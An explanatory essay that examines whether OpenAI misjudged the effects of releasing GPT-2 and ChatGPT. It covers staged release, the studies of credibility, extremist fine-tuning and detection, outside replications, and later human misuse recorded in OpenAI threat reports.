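# AI developers misjudging the impact of their own releases: GPT-2, ChatGPT and after

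## What did OpenAI release in 2019 and 2022, and what would misjudging a release mean?

OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, has twice become a standard example of a developer misjudging the public effects of its own work. In February 2019 it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full version nine months later, after finding little misuse. In November 2022 it put a chatbot called ChatGPT on the web as a "research preview", and ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products on record. The usual account is that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 and greatly underestimated the impact of ChatGPT.

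That account may be right, but it combines several kinds of judgment, and it is hard to say whether OpenAI got anything wrong without considering each one separately. Knowing what the company released makes that easier.

### Language models, weights and APIs

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

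P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words.) In training, engineers run the model on a great deal of real text and nudge its internal numbers so that the words people actually wrote get higher probabilities. Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and whoever has them can run the model. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. Nobody trained it separately to translate or summarise. It picked up a little of both because web pages contain examples of both.

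A developer can share such a model by publishing its weights or by offering access through an application programming interface (API). Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it on new material or strip out its safety filters, and the developer cannot monitor this or recall the weights. With an API, the weights stay on the developer's own computers, and other people's software sends text to the model and receives text back. The developer can then see the traffic and cut off a customer.

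OpenAI (2020) gave this as one of three reasons for offering GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, only through an API; the others were revenue and the expense of running so large a model. The company explained that it was hard to predict what people would do with the model, and that it could tighten access to an API later. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described a case where this control had mattered. It and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were abusing its models. With the model weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

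*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Irene Solaiman, who wrote it, was lead author on OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face. In a staged release, the developer publishes successively larger or less restricted versions and reviews the effects between steps. With hosted access, people use the model on the developer's own web page or app. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses this scheme as a starting point, along with "structured access", in which a developer offers a model through a controlled interface so that it can monitor use and revoke permission.

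Solaiman's scale measures control, which is a poor guide to audience size. ChatGPT was a hosted web page and so more controlled than GPT-2, whose weights could be downloaded, but vastly more people used it.

### From continuing text to answering people

GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued text and had no particular tendency to answer the person typing. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", such a model may well add "What is the capital of Spain?", because many web pages list quiz questions one after another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explained that this problem arises because the models are trained to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

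Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they applied to GPT-3 in three steps.

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to prompts, many of which came from users of OpenAI's API. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 such prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several of the model's responses from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
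3. The researchers then adjusted the first model so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully built prompt with worked examples.

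InstructGPT had mostly the same knowledge and abilities as GPT-3, but users needed much less skill to get good results from it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training method as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by applying the same method to conversation. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies. The post compares how ChatGPT and InstructGPT answered a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit. The underlying model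 came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, so some form of the model that startled the public in December had existed for most of the year.

The sequence of releases ran as follows.

| Date | Release | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Weights of the smallest version only |
| May 2019 | GPT-2, 355 million | Weights; selected research partners also got the larger versions |
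| August 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million | Weights |
| November 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Weights of the full version |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | API, in a private test for approved customers |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | API, as the default models |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A free web page |

(The first announcements gave the two smallest GPT-2 models as 117 and 345 million parameters; the table follows the later figures.)

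In 2020, OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and it considered open-ended applications, where a user could generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially prone to misuse. Yet ChatGPT, released in 2022, was about as open-ended as an application can be. By then OpenAI could rely on RLHF and an automatic content filter, and it presented the launch as part of "iterative deployment", its name for releasing systems in stages and learning about their risks from real use.

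### Four things a developer can get wrong

The most obvious thing a developer can misjudge about a release is capability, meaning what the model can do in competent hands. OpenAI's public statements about capability were fairly sober for both GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In its GPT-2 post, OpenAI said the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In its ChatGPT post, it warned of answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

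Misuse is deliberate harmful use, such as spam, fraud or propaganda. Capability alone doesn't determine whether a model will be misused. Propagandists may ignore a model that can write propaganda because they lack the skill to run it, already have cheap writers, or haven't heard of it.

A developer can also misjudge a release's reach, meaning how many people will use it, how soon and for what. In its 2019 post, OpenAI anticipated products like ChatGPT, listing writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents" among the likely uses of systems like GPT-2. It did not estimate when these would arrive or how many people would use them.

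Finally, public reaction can differ greatly from what the developer wrote. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish GPT-2, described arguments on Twitter and Reddit and many press stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". People have attributed that phrase to OpenAI ever since, including in the opening of The Decoder's 2026 retrospective, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The phrase does not appear in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, which cites "concerns about malicious applications" and calls its release decision an experiment.

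OpenAI's main judgment about GPT-2 was whether bad actors would use it, while its main judgment about ChatGPT was whether ordinary people would be interested. The company could have overestimated spammers' interest in 2019 and underestimated that of students and office workers in 2022 without contradicting itself, because those would be mistakes about different groups of people.

### Forecasts, precautions and framings

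Whether they were mistakes at all depends on what kind of statement OpenAI was making.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with some probability. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) forecast that using language models, for good or bad purposes, would take less skill and fewer resources over time. Some OpenAI employees made informal forecasts before the ChatGPT launch, according to a press account quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2023). They bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Later events can show a forecast to be wrong, and in this case every guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

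A developer takes a precaution because something might happen that would be bad enough to justify waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 5% chance of serious harm from a release and thinks a delay would prevent half of that harm. The delay is then worthwhile if its downsides amount to less than 2.5% of the harm (0.05 × 0.5). But nineteen times out of twenty, no harm would have occurred anyway, and the delay will look pointless. The absence of harm afterwards is therefore little evidence of whether the precaution was sensible. That depends on whether 5% was a fair estimate, whether waiting would have helped, and what other people lost by the wait. Officially, at least, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a precaution. Its announcement says of the decision, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

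The "research preview" framing presented ChatGPT's launch as an early test for gathering feedback. In the launch post, OpenAI said it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, but it didn't predict how many people would use it. The label on its own is weaker evidence of OpenAI's expectations than the betting pool, because a company may call a product a preview when it expects little interest, wants forgiveness for errors, or does want feedback.

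A decision can be judged *ex ante*, by what people knew or could have known when they made it, or *ex post*, by how things turned out. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money ex post but made no error ex ante. People who argue about GPT-2 often have different standards in mind. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who signed the 2019 announcement and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in its new post on its approach to safety. He complained that the post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a rule leaves hardly any room for precautions, which are meant to be taken before there is conclusive evidence.

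### The same builders?

Only some of the people involved in OpenAI's judgment of GPT-2 were still at the company when it released ChatGPT. Seven people signed the February 2019 announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. At the end of 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. Clark left the same month, and he and both Amodeis later founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Amanda Askell, who signed the May 2019 update on the staged release, was also at Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper came out in March 2022.

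In a Fortune interview, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said the group that left OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not make them safe. If he is right, the people who left were more likely than most of their colleagues to expect the next model to have large effects, and OpenAI made its 2022 decisions without them.

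Others stayed. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, left in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*), and Brundage left that October (Fortune, 2024). Wu was a lead author of the InstructGPT paper. The long list of acknowledgements under the ChatGPT post names none of the seven, though it includes Greg Brockman and John Schulman, who had commented on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement. The list credits people who built the system, who were not necessarily the ones who decided to launch it. The company had also changed. It launched its first commercial product, the API, in 2020, so by November 2022 it had been selling access to its models for more than two years.

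## What did OpenAI fear from GPT-2, and how did it test the fear?

OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 began with its own staff playing with the model. Toby Shevlane interviewed several OpenAI employees, whom he gave pseudonyms, for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share risky research. A senior employee told him that people in the company spent 2018 trying out GPT-2 and asking each other whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", but nobody was sure. Some colleagues said OpenAI shouldn't release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, the same employee sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the model had become.

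Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding the model. The employee said that doing so was also "a symbolic thing". Models were improving fast, and he thought researchers had to change their publishing habits before a really dangerous one arrived. In January 2019, researchers at Google had described a related system and called writing long, realistic articles an exciting use for it. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the discussion first. Later tests of GPT-2 could therefore address only some of the reasons for withholding it, because the others concerned models that didn't exist yet.

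### The announcement of February 2019

In its post of 14 February 2019, OpenAI named four malicious uses for systems like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

It also named four beneficial uses: writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It gave no probabilities for any of these. It argued instead that text generators, like the image and video generators before them, make it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns.

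OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It kept back the larger models, the training data and the training code. It admitted that it wasn't sure of the decision and that other researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit who reproduced it at first and give the field time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but didn't promise to release anything more.

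The term "staged release" came later, in an update to the post in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a change of stance, whereas Solaiman and colleagues, in OpenAI's own report, wrote as if the company had chosen a staged release from the start. The critics of February were reacting to a refusal with no end date. (OpenAI didn't write "too dangerous to release" in its later GPT-2 posts either.)

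### "Nothing special"

Many researchers replied that GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward. Shevlane quotes one who joked on Twitter that the model was now dangerous because its perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous best.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. It comes from the probability P that the model gives to a passage of n words:

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

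Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that was always choosing between ten equally likely words would have a perplexity of 10. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.48.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, pointed to a different test. LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts a missing word that a reader can guess only by following a long passage. GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and roughly 1 to 2 for people. Zelikman agreed that the method was not very new and that most of the gain came from more data and computing power. But LAMBADA seems the more relevant test here, since a fake article must stay coherent from one paragraph to the next.

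In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard thought the researchers were judging GPT-2 by the wrong measure. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models. He accepted that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of its predecessor. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, and he argued that showing something can be done is often the most important step in a technology's development. He was right to separate scientific novelty from impact, because a scientifically unremarkable model can still have new effects.

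Hugh Zhang, who wrote the essay in The Gradient urging OpenAI to publish, doubted that any of GPT-2's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use. He complained that OpenAI had picked its best samples, and that its showpiece began with a prompt about English-speaking unicorns, which made nonsense harder to notice. Even so, the sample contradicted itself by naming the animals after their "distinctive horn" and then describing them as having four horns. Zhang later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the selected ones. The correction weakens his complaint about selection but doesn't affect his point about the contradiction.

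### "Anyone can copy it"

An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Howard worked out what that would cost. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained for a month on eight graphics processors, the chips that do most of the work in training. So a copy would need about 80 processors for a month. That meant ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each, or about $50,000, and perhaps twice as much after some trial and error. (The cost later collapsed. Willison (2024) reported that the smallest GPT-2 now took 90 minutes and about $20 to train from scratch.)

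If reproducing GPT-2 cost $100,000, withholding it would stop students and small companies but not a foreign government that wanted to sway an election, and Howard thought a foreign government was the most likely abuser. He thought the best defence was for many people to use the same tools to identify and answer disinformation. But he welcomed a couple of months of warning. People who find a flaw in software normally help others prepare before they publish the details, and he didn't want AI researchers to abandon that practice. He was sure that people would use GPT-2 maliciously, but he said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

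Zelikman also expected a copy within a few months but firmly supported OpenAI. The delay gave lawmakers some opportunity to respond, and he wanted the field to practise on a fairly low-stakes case.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term used for software flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, rejected the comparison. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the company that makes the software, then publishes once the company has fixed it. No company could fix the public's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. EFF argued that secrecy would make matters worse, since powerful institutions would copy the model while everyone else stayed ignorant of it.

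Almost everyone in this argument agreed that copies would come soon. They disagreed about whether anyone would do something useful in the meantime.

### "Secrecy breaks the rules of the field"

In 2019, researchers who worked on language models usually published them in full, as Google had done with BERT a few months earlier. Zhang feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and end a practice that had let researchers build on one another's work within days. He thought society should restrict what he called destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. But he put GPT-2 with the deceptive technologies, which lose most of their power once people know about them. He argued that Photoshop did little damage because everyone knew photographs could be altered, which few people had known when Stalin erased his enemies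 from them. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay, and he asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Zelikman replied that text is different. Photographs usually support what someone has said in words, and people can't distrust all words without losing something. Websites could check every user's identity, but that would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but that would strengthen echo chambers. They could write at greater length than a machine could manage, but few people want to write an essay for every comment. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grass-roots support. Someone had flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike). Those fakes could be spotted because nearly all of them followed the same format, but GPT-2 could have written each one differently.

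EFF also complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before other researchers could, and that some of those journalists had produced headlines about a robot apocalypse. It said OpenAI had published a list of dangers rather than a serious risk assessment, and asked it to at least give academics full access. OpenAI did open the model to a few outsiders in May, but on tight terms.

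### How OpenAI decided on each size

OpenAI made three more release decisions, in May, August and November. (The 774-million model appears in its posts up to May as 762 million, another of the early counts that it later corrected.)

In its May update, OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the 355-million version:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, and how much human help the model needed
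- how soon other people were likely to build and publish something similar
- signs of actual misuse, and experts' guesses about misuse that nobody could see
- demonstrations of what the model could do, such as a generator of fake product reviews
- demand for the model from people with good uses for it
- the views of experts and others with a stake in the matter

OpenAI judged this version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and it believed that many others could already train an equivalent. It didn't explain how it weighed these factors or what finding would have stopped the next release. In August it said only that a partner's results or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model "could change" its plan.

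Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three levels of skill: amateurs, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns before. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to the press coverage. The method was suited to catching amateurs, and they acknowledged that they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

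OpenAI also gave four outside groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The standard contract allowed research use only. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Each new partner was another possible source of leaks, which was some reason to keep the group small. Solaiman later gave the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

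### Did people believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first tested readers' reactions to hand-picked stories generated by GPT-2. The model continued a real New York Times article, and a person chose the best few of about 20 attempts. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found such stories credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. In the same post, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and said the finding had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

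A propagandist who wants thousands of stories won't choose each one by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second survey without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the opening sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

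| Model | Average credibility (1 to 10) | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gain from 355 million to 774 million parameters was statistically significant, but the gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion was not. OpenAI said in November that the small size of the last gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

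With the 774-million model already public, it was reasonable to ask how much more harm the full one could do. But 200 readers per model is not many, and Kreps and McCain themselves expected the difference to become significant with a larger sample. The full model also got the highest rating on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, against 14 for the 774-million model, and a propagandist who can throw away bad stories will care about the best ones. Judging each model against the last one released can also let small increases in risk add up to a large one that nobody has judged as a whole.

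The readers' comments are perhaps more worrying than the averages. Many couldn't follow the logic of their story and some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written it. Solaiman and colleagues noted that readers often spotted errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Accuracy improved more with model size than believability did, but believability mattered more to readers, which helps explain why the larger models scored only slightly higher.

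### Could extremists adapt it?

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury asked whether extremists could make GPT-2 write in their own voice. They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of texts. They built four sets:

- for white supremacism, the manifestos of five right-wing attackers
- for jihadist Islamism, translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State
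- for anarchism, 22 issues of a magazine and a book
- for Marxism-Leninism, works by Lenin, Mao and others

They prompted each of the four resulting models with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then used the last sentence of the latest output as the next prompt, repeating this three times and joining the outputs into one text. This produced about 50 long texts per model. They also collected several dozen texts that the models wrote without a prompt.

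The researchers could not score ideology directly, so they looked for each model's most distinctive words and checked whether software could sort the texts by topic. The models had picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the texts fell into fairly clear groups. Some texts got the ideology wrong. One from the white-supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training set quoted arguments against Christianity to rebut them.

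This was evidence that fine-tuned GPT-2 models could produce propaganda, and it seemed to count against release. It did not show that the propaganda would persuade anyone (a survey of readers was still to come) or that any extremist group wanted such a tool. It also had little bearing on the last decision, whether to release the largest model. Anyone could already download and fine-tune three of the four sizes, so the risk applied to public weights in general and was no special reason to hold back the fourth.

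### Could anyone detect it?

Releasing GPT-2 would be less dangerous if websites could spot machine-written text. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from real web pages. Solaiman and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 real passages and 5,000 generated ones, and it classified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy.

A detector that is 95% accurate is less useful than it sounds when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website receives a million posts and 1% of them are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it would also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be. This is why OpenAI said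 in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The detector had other weaknesses. Its accuracy fell below about 90% for passages shorter than roughly 70 words, which include many social media posts. Accuracy also depended on how the software chose each word from the model's list of probabilities, such as whether it drew from every possible word or only from the 40 likeliest. A detector trained on text made in one of these ways could do no better than chance on text made in another, though training on varied samples largely fixed this. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. When the Middlebury group tried another team's detector on its extremist texts, the detector missed most of them. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts would be good grounds for suspicion.

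Larger models wrote text that was harder to detect, which was a reason for caution. But detectors trained on a larger model's output worked better, and they caught smaller models' text too, which was a reason to give researchers the largest model. OpenAI said the final release was partly meant to help with detection, though it considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone.

### Outsiders build their own

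While OpenAI ran its tests, other people were copying the model, some because OpenAI had refused them full access. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI wanted to study machine-written disinformation. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI offered them a smaller version through a demonstration page, where they could not change how it chose its words. So between April and late May 2019 they built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news from a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also turned Grover into a detector, and Zellers argued that researchers could not build defences without having the generators. At first the team withheld its largest generator from the public, partly out of respect for people who shared OpenAI's worries, but it published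 the training code and gave copies of the generator to researchers who emailed.

In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using computing time from a Google programme that he valued at about $43,000. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and two of the model's builders talked to him for an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then persuaded him not to publish, arguing that releasing this model would probably do little harm but that OpenAI was trying to establish a habit of caution that the field would need later. *The hacker learns to trust*, a forum post from the time, quotes Leahy's explanation that safety norms have to exist before someone builds something truly dangerous. His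 copy was weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had released, so withholding it protected nobody directly, and its value was symbolic, as OpenAI's staff had had in mind from the start. In an *Addendum* he admitted to "rookie mistakes", such as letting his training and test data mix.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, were not persuaded. In August, they and their colleagues announced a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2* and published its weights. Neither student had worked on language modelling before. They adapted Grover's code, gathered their own collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and put the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate for a month's training. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests, though according to Shevlane it was generally a little worse than the full GPT-2 and better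 than the 774-million-parameter version. They too had first wanted to study OpenAI's model and had not been given access. OpenAI's tight control over researchers' access therefore helped to produce both the first public rival to its full model and the Grover code it was built on.

OpenAI had written on 20 August that nobody had yet published a model of that size. The Brown post came out two days later.

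Google's staff had lent computing time to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team because the company wanted researchers to train large models on its chips instead of Nvidia's. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that the Google team asked them to release their model quietly. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users specify the kind of text they wanted. The Grover team then released its largest model.

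Some companies did hold back. Hugging Face said it would not publish a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 kept to OpenAI's schedule even though it thought the fake-news risk was overstated. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. Companies, unlike students, had managers and press officers who could enforce such a choice. Shevlane estimated that the staged release delayed a malicious person's access to a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months, and he called it a partial success.

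Even people who liked the idea of that delay were divided on it. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that a staged release wasn't much use for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Clark defended it on similar grounds, saying that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

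OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. It said that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups' copies of the model had also weakened the case for waiting, and a senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. Publicly, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

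## Did the misuse predicted for GPT-2 arrive?

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" on the day it published the full GPT-2, in November 2019. It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. This is the main evidence for the usual view that the fear was groundless.

The finding covered only the nine months before the full model's release, when OpenAI had given the public only smaller versions, the largest of them for just 11 weeks. OpenAI had also searched mainly in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. But they wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking the most skilled groups, and they thought governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do it.

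How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. Imagine that OpenAI saw a 30% chance that amateurs were misusing the model, and that its monitoring would catch them 80% of the time. Finding nothing should then lower the 30% to about 8%. Imagine that it also saw a 30% chance that a government was misusing the model, but would catch a government only 10% of the time. Finding nothing should lower that 30% only to about 28%. (All these numbers are invented.)

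Once the full model's weights were public, OpenAI could see even less of what people did with it.

### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3 than GPT-2, because it offered GPT-3 only through its API. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Some of the increase from no cases to hundreds must come from better monitoring, so we can't use the two findings to work out how much more people misused GPT-3 than GPT-2.

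OpenAI had expected misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes program code, and had built its rules and detection systems around them. It then ran into spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in its risk assessments. Spam had been on the 2019 list, so the surprise was how common it was. Racist role-play had not been on the list, and it is harder to say whom it harms if the user keeps it private.

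OpenAI capped the length of text that GPT-3 would produce because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts that draw attention to misleading material.

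### Clark's verdict in 2024

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, revisited the list in 2024 in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He concluded that everything on it had happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. The misuse had so far mattered less than OpenAI had expected, and in his view "the internet still has integrity". He thought the most disruptive use had been low-grade content produced to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed as a malicious use.

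Clark wrote that OpenAI had seen these dangers as imminent, but his own public comments at the time were more cautious. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* quotes him in 2019 as "not sounding the alarm" yet, though he added that this might change after "two or three more years of progress". That points to 2021 or 2022, which was roughly right as a date for when to start worrying. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of GPT-3 abusers by March 2022, and it released ChatGPT that November.

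Solaiman and colleagues had also warned in 2019 that a simple public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, as an easy-to-use app had let them make faked videos. They called this a substantial threat but said its timing was hard to predict.

Clark judged the list as a whole. The table scores the four predictions separately, using cases OpenAI has documented up to October 2026.

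| Prediction in 2019 | Did it happen? | On record by | Scale in a large known case | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Yes | February 2025 | About 100 articles | Usually low |
| Impersonating people | Yes | February 2026 | At least six fake law firms | High for victims of fraud |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Yes | 2024 | Thousands of fake accounts | Low for public opinion, sometimes high for the person attacked |
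| Spam and phishing | Yes | March 2022 | Hundreds of targets at a time | High for victims of fraud |

None of these cases involved GPT-2. Most come from the threat reports OpenAI has published since early 2024, which describe accounts it caught and banned. The reports therefore leave out anyone OpenAI didn't catch and anyone who used another company's model. Much of the evidence about harm comes from what the offenders typed into ChatGPT, and they may have been exaggerating to impress their bosses.

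### Fake posts and planted articles

Influence operations have mass-produced social media posts, much as OpenAI feared, but usually to little effect. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI described a campaign in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. A typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions.

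In another case from the same year, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same model had written all the tweets at once, OpenAI concluded that the difference probably came from the number of followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that a lack of easily produced text was not what held most propagandists back.

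Long articles have had more success. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI reported the first case it had seen of a Chinese group placing long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. A year later it described a user, probably in Russia, who wrote commentary for African news sites. Many of the pieces appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles by Godsin and no credible evidence that he existed. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg.

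OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread, from 1 for activity that stays on one platform up to 6. A 4 means the material has reached mainstream media. The Rudnev and Godsin campaigns both scored a low 4 because news sites had published some of their articles, but their social media posts achieved very little. So OpenAI's original worry about long text looks more justified now than it did in 2022, though a cap on length would hardly have stopped people who needed only a few dozen articles.

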